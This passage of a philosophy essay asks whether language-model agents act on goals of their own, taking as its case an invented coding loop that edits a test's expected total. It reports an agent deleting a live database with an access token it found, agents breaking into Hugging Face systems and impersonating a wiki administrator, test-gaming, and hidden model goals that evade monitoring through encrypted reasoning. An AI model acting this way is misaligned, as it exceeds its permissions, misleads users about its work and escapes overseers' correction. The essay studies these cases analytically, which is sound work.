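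It is hard to find out whether a model acted on a goal of its own. Its training and input determine the probabilities of the possible tokens, and random sampling picks among them without adding an objective. When the model pursues a goal that its prompt contains, these facts already explain what it does. An explanation that adds a goal of the model's own may fit the same behavior just as well.

Statisticians say that a quantity is not identified when different values of it would produce the same data. The consequence can be written with Bayes' rule, where B is the observed behaviour, G is the hypothesis that the model has a further goal of its own, and N is the hypothesis that it has none:

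P(G | B) / P(N | B) = [P(B | G) / P(B | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)]

If both hypotheses make the behaviour equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1, so observing the behaviour leaves the odds unchanged and is evidence neither for nor against an inner goal. Shkolnikov therefore presents a problem of identification, not a proof that there is no inner goal. He concludes that no experiment he knows of establishes agency from deceptive behaviour, and he leaves open that a model could have an objective that persists when the prompt changes. Preferring the hypothesis with fewer goals because it is simpler is a judgement about the prior odds, which the behaviour does not support.

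Outside causes and an inner goal can also both explain the same behavior. A guard dog may bark because it was trained to, and the training may have worked by making the dog want strangers to leave. If training gave a model a goal in a similar way, the training would cause the model's behavior through that goal. Shkolnikov would still count the goal as supplied from outside, so his conclusion about ownership depends on the disputed assumption that a goal must originate in a system to be its own.

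The scaffold also complicates the question, because it can change the objective, carry out commands and demand more work after a failed check. Shkolnikov suggests testing the model without it. If the model then stops persisting, or its objective changes substantially without the prompts or checks, he attributes the goal to outside sources. If the model keeps going, he draws no conclusion about whether the goal is its own, because a model with no objective would also produce text until it generated an end marker.

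Shkolnikov applies this view to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Furze (2026) explains in *Rogue AI* that OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had relaxed some of its usual safeguards because it was relying on an isolated environment. The isolation failed, and the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Shkolnikov regards this as strong evidence of capability and of a risk to control, but not of malicious or deceptive agency. On his reading, the prompt supplied the objective, and the scaffold kept calling the model until it reached a stopping condition that people had defined.

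### The argument from embodiment

Shkolnikov's conclusion could change with better experiments. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue instead from a definition of agency. They concede that models would easily qualify as agents if having a mind meant drawing inferences from representations of the world, since a model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella. But they favour embodied theories, which trace minds to the activity of living bodies, and they adopt three conditions for autonomous agency: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar.

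Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism makes the membrane and chemical network that the bacterium consists of. But engineers build a model and keep it running, and the numbers set in training don't change as the model produces text. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the candidate agent would be, since it might be the text being processed, the operations that transform that text or the hardware underneath. A scaffold that keeps a memory file lets a loop's output affect its later runs, but the loop still doesn't build or repair itself.

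Under the normativity condition, a system's goals must arise from its need to sustain itself. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because of how the bacterium sustains itself. Human norms can also come from an identity built from habits and projects, as when a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model has no such stake in anything, and that people chose the measure of error that its training reduced. They call its output "purpose-structured" because it derives from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

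Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them, and they take this as a sign that models lack norms. This is less convincing for current loops. In Anthropic's four-turn example, the loop found and repaired the failures after a single request. But Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that a loop can correct an error without having anything at stake.

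Interactional asymmetry requires a system to be the source of its behaviour. A nurse's care may be good for a patient, but it is not the patient's action. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a bare model as reactive, rolling downhill from whatever prompt it receives. They allow that a loop is different, because its output becomes part of its next input and the scaffold adds memory, plans and tools, so the loop can partly reshape the slope it rolls down. They think this brings a loop closer to meeting the condition, but that without individuality and normativity it still falls short of agency.

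They therefore distinguish operations, whose end state is defined by people outside the machine, from actions, which an agent defines from within. On this account, the edit to the test file was an operation.

They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and writes down his goals to regain his agency. The comparison raises a difficulty for Shkolnikov's proposal to remove the scaffold. Leonard might stop pursuing a goal if he lost his notes, but this would not show that the goal had belonged to the notes.

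The embodied argument reaches a stronger conclusion than Shkolnikov's, but its premise is more disputed. The causal theory of action does not require an agent to maintain itself, so someone who accepts that theory can agree with everything Barandiaran and Almendros say about bacteria and still think that a model might act. Finding a persistent inner objective would help to answer Shkolnikov but not them, because they would deny that a goal installed by training was the system's own norm. Even if a loop is not an agent, the goal behind a particular operation may not have belonged to any person.

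### Text that people and models produce together

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier argues that the agent is the user and the model together. He is responding to Luciano Floridi's claim that systems such as ChatGPT are agents without intelligence. Van Lier reasons that a model needs a user to give it a suitable prompt, check the result and know what to correct, so the two produce meaningful text together. Within this pair, the human supervises the model, which is neither independent nor autonomous. The pair does not lack intelligence, because the human has to understand what would make the text meaningful.

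This is a good description of someone drafting a letter with a chatbot. It fits a long coding run less well, since the user may write one request and return when the work is finished. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, themselves observe that some loops need little or no human intervention to complete a task. The user still sets the task and may inspect the result, but calling this joint production leaves it mostly unclear who guided the steps in between.

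### The dispute over "rogue AI"

A public version of the view spread in the autumn of 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscured important issues. Later in September, the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, reported that AI enthusiasts reacted angrily. Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian technology news article *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?*, reported that specialists found the advice too categorical.

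Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, gives the fullest argument for this view, defining going rogue as independently deciding to do something prohibited. OpenAI's agents had been doing routine data collection and turned to hacking when websites did not give them what they needed. Higgins saw no sign that anyone had prohibited hacking, and argued that calling agents "rogue" lets companies avoid responsibility for restricting them. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

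Higgins is right that an agent cannot break a rule that nobody made, but that doesn't settle whose goal the hacking served. An employee who does something no rule forbids still acts for their own reasons. Higgins also writes that, without proper restrictions, agents will attempt to complete their tasks by whatever means are available. This explains the agents' behaviour by a goal, and if it also predicts what they do, an interpretationist would say that they have that goal. We can also hold companies responsible without denying that their software has goals.

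In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI can’t really “go rogue”*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares AI to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after remembering from an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. It would be absurd to say that the child had escaped containment, and Navaroli thinks such language is just as misplaced for AI. The example counts against the dramatic language, but it gives no reason to deny that a loop acts, because the child wanted to play a game, worked out how to get online and did so intentionally.

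People who reject the word also disagree about how worried to be. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI, whereas Furze thinks the incidents should worry us precisely because none involved a rogue AI.

### Means that nobody supplied

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working at PocketOS, a small software company, in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system used to try out changes. According to Brinsa, the agent ran into a problem with a credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa, who argues against treating such systems as independent, writes that the agent "decided on its own" to fix the problem.

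Moody describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board while solving tasks. They created an account whose name looked like the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. There is no sign that anyone asked for or wanted the deletion or the impersonation. If all of a loop's goals come from people, these subgoals need an explanation.

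The usual reply is that choosing a means is not the same as having an end. When a chess program sacrifices its queen in a way its programmers never foresaw, people don't conclude that it wants to lose queens. Davidson divides a primary reason into a pro attitude and a belief, which makes the reply more precise. A loop that finds a new way to carry out its instructions may have only a new belief, or something that works like one, while the attitude still comes from the people who gave the instructions. Shkolnikov adds that a strategy can be new to the task and still be a recombination of patterns from training.

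The reply is convincing as long as the means serve the supplied end and the loop drops them when they no longer do. Animals sometimes keep using a means after it stops serving its original end. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe capuchin monkeys that learn from their peers to crack things open with a stone to get food. A monkey that has learned this can develop a new goal of cracking open any object it comes across. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system pursues goals given by its designer or nature, but that an agent can also form new goals shaped by its own history.

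They did not think that the leading language models of 2024 met this standard. They made a partial exception for characters that a language model controlled in a simulated town, which they thought could count as agents inside the simulation because the characters remembered events and made plans. A coding loop would provide similar evidence if it habitually edited tests and kept doing so after passing them no longer mattered. That goal would then probably not belong to the people who wrote the current prompt.

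The reply is also less convincing when an action defeats the goal it was supposed to serve. Changing the expected total cannot correct the invoices, so the edit must serve another goal, such as getting the tests to pass. The company's prompt mentions passing tests, but the company wanted that only as a sign of working software. The goal that best fits the edit therefore matches the prompt's wording but not what any person wanted. A defender can say that the loop pursued the company's goal with a false belief about how to achieve it. That is less plausible if the model's reasoning includes the fact that the invoices will still be wrong.

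Another possibility is that training rewarded passing tests by any means, which would explain why the same shortcut appeared under many different companies' prompts. But the developers who set up the training may not have wanted the shortcut either, in which case they caused a goal that they didn't have themselves. If we count everything that comes from training as belonging to people, no behaviour of a trained model could be evidence that it had a goal of its own.

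### The verdict on the edited test

On this view, nothing in the loop intentionally edited the test. Each part of the run has an outside source, but none of the people involved wanted the result.

| Part of the run | Where it came from | What the people behind it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The run itself | The user's request | Correct invoices |
| The aim of passing every test | The company's prompt | Working software |
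| Further attempts after a failure | The scaffold's stopping rule | A finished repair |
| The idea of changing the expected total | Probably patterns from training | A model that is good at programming |

By the accordion effect, we can say that these people changed the expected total, but they did so unintentionally.

On Van Lier's account, the edit would be part of a joint product that the user supervised badly. Shkolnikov's argument supports the more cautious conclusion that the edit is no evidence of a goal belonging to the model. If the edits stopped when the company removed the instruction about tests and the scaffold's check, he would attribute the goal to those sources. That result would show the company what to change, but it would not show that anyone there had wanted the tests to pass even if the invoices were wrong.

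## The view that the assembled system is the agent

The model wrote the tool call that changed the expected total, and the scaffold ran it. No person wanted the change, and no single part of the loop made it alone, so perhaps the agent is the whole loop. A person can want a haircut even though no region of their brain wants one, and the model and scaffold together might similarly want the tests to pass.

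The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, defend this view for what they call language agents. A language agent is a language model inside a program that lets the system observe, remember and plan. The program keeps files that record the system's observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary English, and calls the model to process them. The paper compares the model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the person's thinking but isn't the person. On its own, the model can't form new memories or carry out a long plan.

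### How a language agent plans a party

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil made their partial exception for these characters.) Each character starts with a text backstory that gives an occupation, relationships and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how the system runs a character in an essay on AI risk. The scaffold writes each thing the character observes into a "memory stream". The stream soon becomes unwieldy, so the model scores memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. In a step called reflection, the model draws general conclusions about the character's values and relationships, which also go into the stream. The model uses the goals and the important memories to write a detailed plan for the next day, and it can revise the plan when something unexpected happens.

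One character's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met the other residents, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. The parts of this system fit Davidson's theory fairly well.

| Item in the system | In the party example | Role in Davidson's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the backstory | Planning a Valentine's Day party | Pro attitude |
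| Observation in the memory stream | What a resident said they would enjoy | Belief about the circumstances |
| Link between the goal and a particular step | Inviting this resident would help the party | Belief that completes the primary reason |
| Plan for the day | Visit the residents and invite them | Intention |
| Text describing what the character does | Inviting a resident | Basic action, if the system is the agent |

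The third row fits least well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the system believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence saying so, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". But Davidson's primary reason requires a belief about the particular action, and the stream may contain no sentence about how inviting this resident would help. The model may make that connection only while writing the plan. In that case the desire is in the stream and the belief is in what the model does with it, so only the whole system has a complete primary reason. This supports treating the whole system as the agent. It also means that someone who reads the stream may not find the whole reason there.

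Jerry Fodor, a leading realist about inner representations, set three conditions for a state to count as a real belief or desire. It must have content that can be true or false, or satisfied or not; it must have causal powers; and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the stored sentences meet all three conditions, and that the system's "language of thought" is English. They think the system easily satisfies most less demanding theories too. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, for example, a system desires an outcome if it is disposed to do what would produce that outcome, assuming its beliefs are true. The exceptions are theories that tie belief or desire to conscious experience, such as the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened.

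Stored sentences can satisfy a realist who looks for desires inside the agent, but only if "inside" means inside the system, since the sentences are outside the network. Their effects also depend on how the network processes them. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on the risks of such systems, warns that the model may not interpret a sentence as a human reader would. It cites the discovery of "glitch tokens", strings of text that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. A defender of the view can reply that a stored sentence gets its content from its role in the system, so if the model interprets it oddly, the system has an odd desire. But then reading the sentence is a less reliable way to tell what the system desires.

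### What the thread holds together

Smallville's characters have names and files, so they are easy to tell apart, but it is harder to tell where one agent ends and another begins with an ordinary chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are talking to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity that depends on a conversation's memory thread.

Chalmers uses the prefix "quasi-" to set aside the dispute about whether machines have minds. A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as desiring it, and quasi-beliefs work the same way. Interpretationists offer this as a theory of desire, whereas Chalmers offers it only as a definition of a new term. He admits that the standard is easy to meet, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-desires to cover the apartment. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM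 Interlocutors*, objects that it is too easy to meet to distinguish a language model from ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot. On the causal theory, we would also have to show that something in the system corresponding to the quasi-desire caused the behaviour. It isn't enough that a quasi-desire makes the behaviour intelligible, since Larry's wish for cream soda did that too.

Congdon sets out Chalmers's argument, which identifies the quasi-agent by elimination. It can't be the abstract model, because that is a set of numbers that computes nothing until a machine runs it. It can't be a particular machine either, because one machine serves many conversations and a conversation can move between machines without anyone noticing. A third candidate is a virtual instance, meaning one running copy of the model that several machines implement in turn. But a company can switch models mid-conversation,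 and this doesn't seem to destroy whoever the user was talking to.

The remaining candidate is the thread, a series of model instances in which each one after the first receives the previous one's conversational history as its own context. Since an instance may be handling other conversations too, the thread strictly consists of slices of instances, each covering the time an instance spends on one step of the conversation.

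In a coding loop, the scaffold creates this relation by resending the history. Without it, the calls to the model would be unconnected. Chalmers's view and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's are therefore compatible, although someone could accept the thread view and still think the scaffold only carries the history between calls and isn't part of the agent.

Goldstein has suggested something close to this in a comment on the blog pauldfr, where he writes that each conversation with a model is its own agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks much of the talk about models playing personas, or characters, comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. Unlike Chalmers, Goldstein counts these as real mental states. With Harvey Lederman he defends "objective interpretationism", the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the best theory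 of its behaviour includes them. Geologists accept tectonic plates as real on the same grounds.

If a hundred programmers at the invented company each start a run, then on Goldstein's suggestion there are a hundred agents that share one model. One can edit a test while another refuses, without contradiction. But it is unclear what counts as one "conversation" when loops keep files between runs or start further copies of themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that goals don't reliably belong to a model, an instance or a thread. They imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home network, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open models to probe the router. These systems might all share one goal or have competing goals.

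They propose drawing the boundaries between agents by goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law should treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one. This makes sense for deterrence, but it is awkward for attribution, because we have to know the goals before we can count the agents whose goals a piece of behaviour might serve. Guidance partly helps with this problem, because we can trace which parts of the system receive information about the result and correct for errors without first deciding how many agents there are.

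### Courts and notebooks

Well before language models, philosophers had two precedents for agents with unusual boundaries, one of which is the group. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, and liability requires both a valid contract and a breach of it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
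| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three judges can give inconsistent majority answers even when each judge is consistent. If two of them find that there was a contract and two find that it was breached, a court that reasons from those majority answers must find the defendant liable, even if two of the three judges think otherwise. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that we can't simply infer a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes. A group that is organised to form consistent attitudes and act on them can be an agent in its own right.

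Something similar can happen in a loop. Under Anthropic's `/goal` command, the model that checks the user's condition changes no files, and the model doing the work may already have produced a message that would normally end the run. Only the two together keep working towards the condition, so the persistence belongs to the system, much as the finding of liability belongs to the court.

The comparison is imperfect because judges are already agents who can argue and resign, and a test runner can't do either. A group also needs something to keep its members working towards the same goals. Arbel and colleagues propose corporations that AI systems would run and humans would own, and they predict that these corporations would develop coherent goals over time. The managing systems would depend on the corporation's money and computing power, so they would have reason to share control only with systems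 that had the same goals, and badly organised corporations would go broke. An ordinary coding loop isn't under these pressures, so if its parts work towards one end, that is mostly because a developer arranged them to.

The other precedent is the extended mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that a mind can include things outside the skull. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. He always carries it, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads.

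A file of standing instructions that the scaffold inserts into every request largely meets the availability condition, and models usually follow such files. But it may matter who wrote the instructions. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief also requires that Otto endorsed the information at some earlier time. The company's instruction to make all tests pass is more like an entry that a stranger wrote in Otto's notebook. If Otto reads that entry and acts on it every day without question, it may have become his.

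Critics of the extended mind, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that a thing doesn't become part of a mind just by interacting with it. I think using Otto here raises a more specific difficulty, because he has a mind with or without his notebook, and the notebook adds to it. If the model is like Otto, the files extend the model's mind, and the agent is the model with its notes. Otto's case supports treating the assembled system as the agent only if the model has no beliefs and desires until the scaffold supplies the files, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's comparison with the cortex suggests.

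### Aims that are not in the files

The model might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent built on a future "GPT-10" that has unexpectedly developed some. When the scaffold prompts for a plan for a Valentine's party, the model writes one that secretly promotes those goals instead. The system's files would then record a reason it had for acting, although it acted for a different one.

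They reply that this would be very hard for the model. Nobody tells it that its answers drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. Its weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during operation, so it could pursue a long plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

The reply applies better to Smallville than to current coding loops. The tool definitions and folder permissions in a Codex prompt show that the output has effects. Some of the earlier reasoning that Codex resends is encrypted, so users can't read all of it. A plan also need not be stored if the same model, given similar material, would form it again on every call.

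The conflict can also arise without secrecy. *Scaffolded LLMs* repeats an account by Dan Neidle, who asked AutoGPT, an early language agent, to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. It found some and then tried to alert the UK tax authority. The stored request provides no reason for that step. Arbel and colleagues list six sources for the goals of such a system: the training data, the rewards in alignment training, the rewards for solving checkable problems, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. A file of goals would record goals from at most two of these sources.

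Defenders can count the model's tendencies as part of the system, just as a person's unacknowledged motives are still theirs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish the readable plans, which belong to the agent, from the processing that produces them, which is no more the agent's reason than the firing of neurons is a person's. This distinction works for a model that only carries out the reasoning the scaffold prompts. But a hidden aim that determined which plans were written would be a rival desire. If it produced the same behaviour across scaffolds whose files contained different goals, it would be more natural to attribute it to the model than to the system.

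### Cut histories and replaced models

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal and machine consciousness, denies that there is any lasting entity in a conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* quotes his argument and replies to it. Birch points out that ten steps of a conversation might run in ten data centres, and that each is a separate processing event. He compares this to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor every time. Detailed notes help each doctor continue the treatment, but they don't turn the doctors into one person.

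The reply borrows Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which may also run on machines around the world yet is a real virtual object that keeps its contents. On Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, what matters is psychological continuity, which a chain of memories and intentions can provide regardless of what carries it. Different doctors vary in training and temperament, whereas successive calls to one model combine the same weights with the same history. Birch answers that the model's internal states at one step leave open a great deal about its states at the next. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* argues that this randomness doesn't break the connection, since someone who listed several things to do, picked one at random and did it would still be carrying out their own list.

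Replacing the model makes Birch's comparison much stronger, since a different set of weights then reads the notes. Congdon points out that some services already route each message to whichever model suits it. In principle, one could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and Congdon expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only in the production of each token from the preceding text. He adds that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse the quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a particular context than a psychology.

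These problems are serious for someone who wants to know whether a companion will still exist tomorrow, but they matter less for attributing an action. A reason has to last only long enough to cause the behaviour, and a goal only long enough to guide it. The edit took one turn, and the whole repair took several. If the scaffold switched models halfway and the new model continued from the written plan, the plan would still guide the work. Cutting the history is a bigger problem if the summary drops or changes the goal, because the system then no longer wants what it wanted before. People's goals change too, but rarely because someone shortened their notes. A loop that can write to its own instruction file could even change its desires by editing a line of text.

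### Stored goals and active goals

A goal can also be stored in a file without affecting what the system does. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call part of a system's identity active at a step only if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output. For example, if an assistant's commitment to privacy is in a memory store and the scaffold doesn't retrieve it for the current call, it can't constrain what the assistant does at that step.

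Perrier and Bennett show how this can fool an evaluator. Let p mean that the user's request for correct invoices is active, and q that a ban on editing tests is active. Write ◇p for "p holds at some step within this stretch of the run". Then

◇(p ∧ q) ⇒ ◇p ∧ ◇q

but the implication doesn't hold in reverse. If the request is active only at step one and the ban only at step two, each has been active at some point, but the two were never active together. An evaluator who asks the loop about its task and later about its rules may get two correct answers, although no action was ever chosen with both in view.

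They turn the distinction into two scores. The weak score is the share of stretches in which every ingredient is active at some step, and the strong score is the share in which all are active at the same step. The strong score can never exceed the weak one. Adding a memory store may not close the gap, because retrieval can bring up competing fragments.

This doesn't refute the view that the system has the stored goal, since people have desires they aren't thinking about. Someone who is asleep can still want to finish a degree. But it does help determine which reason the system acted on. A goal that was not active when the model wrote a tool call can't have been part of the primary reason for that call, unless it had already shaped something that was active, such as a plan. Even an active goal may not have been part of the reason, because a sentence can be in the prompt without affecting what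 the model writes.

### The edited test as the system's action

On this view, the loop edited the test intentionally. Its desire for a clean test run came from the company's prompt and the scaffold's check after each turn. Its beliefs came from the test output, which showed the expected and actual totals, and from the connection the model made between changing one of those totals and passing the test. If the system is the agent, running the edit was its basic action. The edit was therefore intentional under the description "getting the last test to pass", though the desire for a clean run does not by itself make it intentional under the description "misleading the user".

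The prompt also contained the user's request for correct invoices, so the system had a second desire, which the edit did nothing to satisfy. An employee told both to do good work and to clear the queue by Friday might likewise act on one instruction and neglect the other. If an earlier summary had left out the user's request, the system would have had no such conflict when the model wrote the edit.

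Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's rule for finding desires doesn't fit the scaffold's check, because the rule applies to sentences and the check is code. Stalnaker's definition, which is based on dispositions, fits better. A loop that starts another turn whenever a test fails is disposed to bring about a clean run, even if no file contains a sentence about wanting one.

If the edits stopped once the company removed the instruction and the check, Shkolnikov would take this as a sign that the goal came from outside. Someone who considers the assembled system the agent would expect the same result, since the company would have removed the system's desire. They disagree about whether the prompt and the scaffold are outside the agent or parts of it, and this experiment can't settle that. If the model kept editing tests in other scaffolds, under prompts that never mentioned passing them, that would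 count more heavily against the assembled-system view.

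## The view that the goals belong to the model or to a character it plays

If a model kept editing tests across different scaffolds and prompts, the goal behind this habit could belong to the model. It might instead belong to a character the model plays, as the ambition in *Macbeth* belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. Developers train their models to play one character by default, a helpful AI assistant, and this character would also appear under every scaffold.

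### What a model represents and what it is disposed to do

Realists about desire look for internal states with the right content and the right effects. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start with the content. They collect five conditions that philosophers have set for a state to represent something, and argue that states inside language models meet all of them:

- the states carry information about the world;
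- they help to cause the system's behaviour;
- the system reasons with them in ways that everyday psychology would lead us to expect;
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent;
- a process of selection, such as evolution or training, gave them this role.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, small separate programs that predict a fact from the numbers inside a network. The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers left every game starting with one of them out of the training data, the model still played those games just as well.

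A model could represent a game board without wanting to win, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models have stable dispositions to act. They don't think that producing only text rules this out, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still want things. They find striking new evidence in coding agents, which break a task into subgoals, write a plan, follow it and try again when a step fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that these agents have desires, because the goals come from a user's prompt and each session starts without any memory of earlier ones. The philosopher Raphaël Millière also argues that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, not real deliberation about norms. An agent's apparent goals may then be a patchwork of tendencies from its training and instructions from the company and the user.

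Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report that Chalmers rejects the model as the bearer of mental states partly for this reason, and that Goldstein and Lederman agree with him.

One reply is Goldstein's suggestion that each conversation is its own agent. Beckmann and Butlin support a version of this by pointing out that the network stores internal results for every token, which later steps can retrieve. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. The steps of a conversation are therefore connected by more than the transcript, and a goal could in principle affect later tokens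 without being readable there. But treating each conversation as its own agent gives up the claim that the model as a whole has a goal.

The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different outputs in different sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that inconsistent answers would then be evidence that the model lies, not that it lacks a mind. A goal of pleasing the user could also explain why the loop edited the test, since the edit allowed it to report success. But almost any output could please somebody, so to test the explanation we would need cases in which the pleasing answer differs from the answer that best fits some other goal.

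In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) also proposes a single goal, but a more modest one. We can predict a chess computer's moves only by treating it as wanting to win a bishop or protect its queen, but we have no grounds for attributing to it any deeper desire than to play chess. Frankish thinks that a chatbot similarly has millions of beliefs and one desire, to play the "chat game" of producing responses that are cooperative by human standards. In his words, it is "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with no desire to inform or advise anyone.

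Frankish was writing about chatbots, and he grants people more desires because their speech is part of a much larger web of behaviour. The text of a coding loop also runs programs and changes files, which makes it harder to justify granting only one desire. A defender could extend the game to include coding, but whether editing the test was a good move would then depend on the rules the model had learned in training, and we would still have to ask what those rules were.

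### The argument from ordinary observation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, don't think we need to look inside the network. They start from what they consider a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and draw a series of everyday inferences from it. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of realising them. Reliable answers are also evidence of knowledge, and whoever knows something believes it. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They consider each inference reasonable but don't claim that it holds by necessity, as when we see someone act and conclude that they intended to.

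They reject two common arguments against this conclusion. The fact that a model predicts text doesn't show that it only predicts text, they say, just as being a basketball player doesn't make Michael Jordan only a basketball player. Nor do they think bizarre errors show that a model has no mind, because children make plenty of those too.

Shkolnikov's argument about identification avoids both mistakes because it doesn't deny that a text predictor could have goals. He could accept every step in the chain and still reject its starting point, since a model might "answer" a question only in the sense that a ball breaks a window.

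Even if the chain holds, we could infer from "ChatGPT changed the expected total" only that ChatGPT intended to change the total in the edited test, not whether it did so to get a clean run, satisfy the user or achieve something else. The name "ChatGPT" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the model, the assembled system or the character that speaks to users.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) approach the question through the meaning of the text a model produces. They defend, up to a point, the idea that a model is like a photocopier or a library, which passes on meaning that people created. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human originals. This idea is harder to defend when a model refers to something new that no human text was about, as a coding loop seems to do whenever it names a function it has just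 written. If such a name refers to anything before a person reads it, the model may have to be a speaker and not only a library.

### How a model comes to play a character

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbot behavior as role play. They drew on an earlier idea that models are simulators, which can produce a great many characters and have no fixed one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea to explain why AI assistants behave as they do. In their account, such a character, or persona, forms in stages.

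During pre-training, a model learns to predict how huge numbers of documents continue. Many are about people, so predicting them well requires some grasp of what people want. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do this, it has to represent David's ambition, but that doesn't mean the model wants the job.

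Developers then format the model's input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and use the model's prediction of the Assistant's next words as the reply. In post-training, they adjust the model to make these replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines the model's representation of the Assistant, and that the model is still simulating a character. They therefore consider it risky to ascribe beliefs and goals to the model but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as readers do with Linda and David.

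On this account, training a model to give a certain response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This prediction fits a surprising result that researchers call emergent misalignment. When they trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code may well be malicious in other ways. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the requests asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request shows only a willingness to follow instructions.

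By the same reasoning, if training had rewarded unrequested edits to tests in the invented case, the Assistant should have become the kind of programmer who cuts corners, and we would expect it to hide unfinished work and exaggerate results as well. If the goal were only to pass tests, we would have no reason to expect these other faults.

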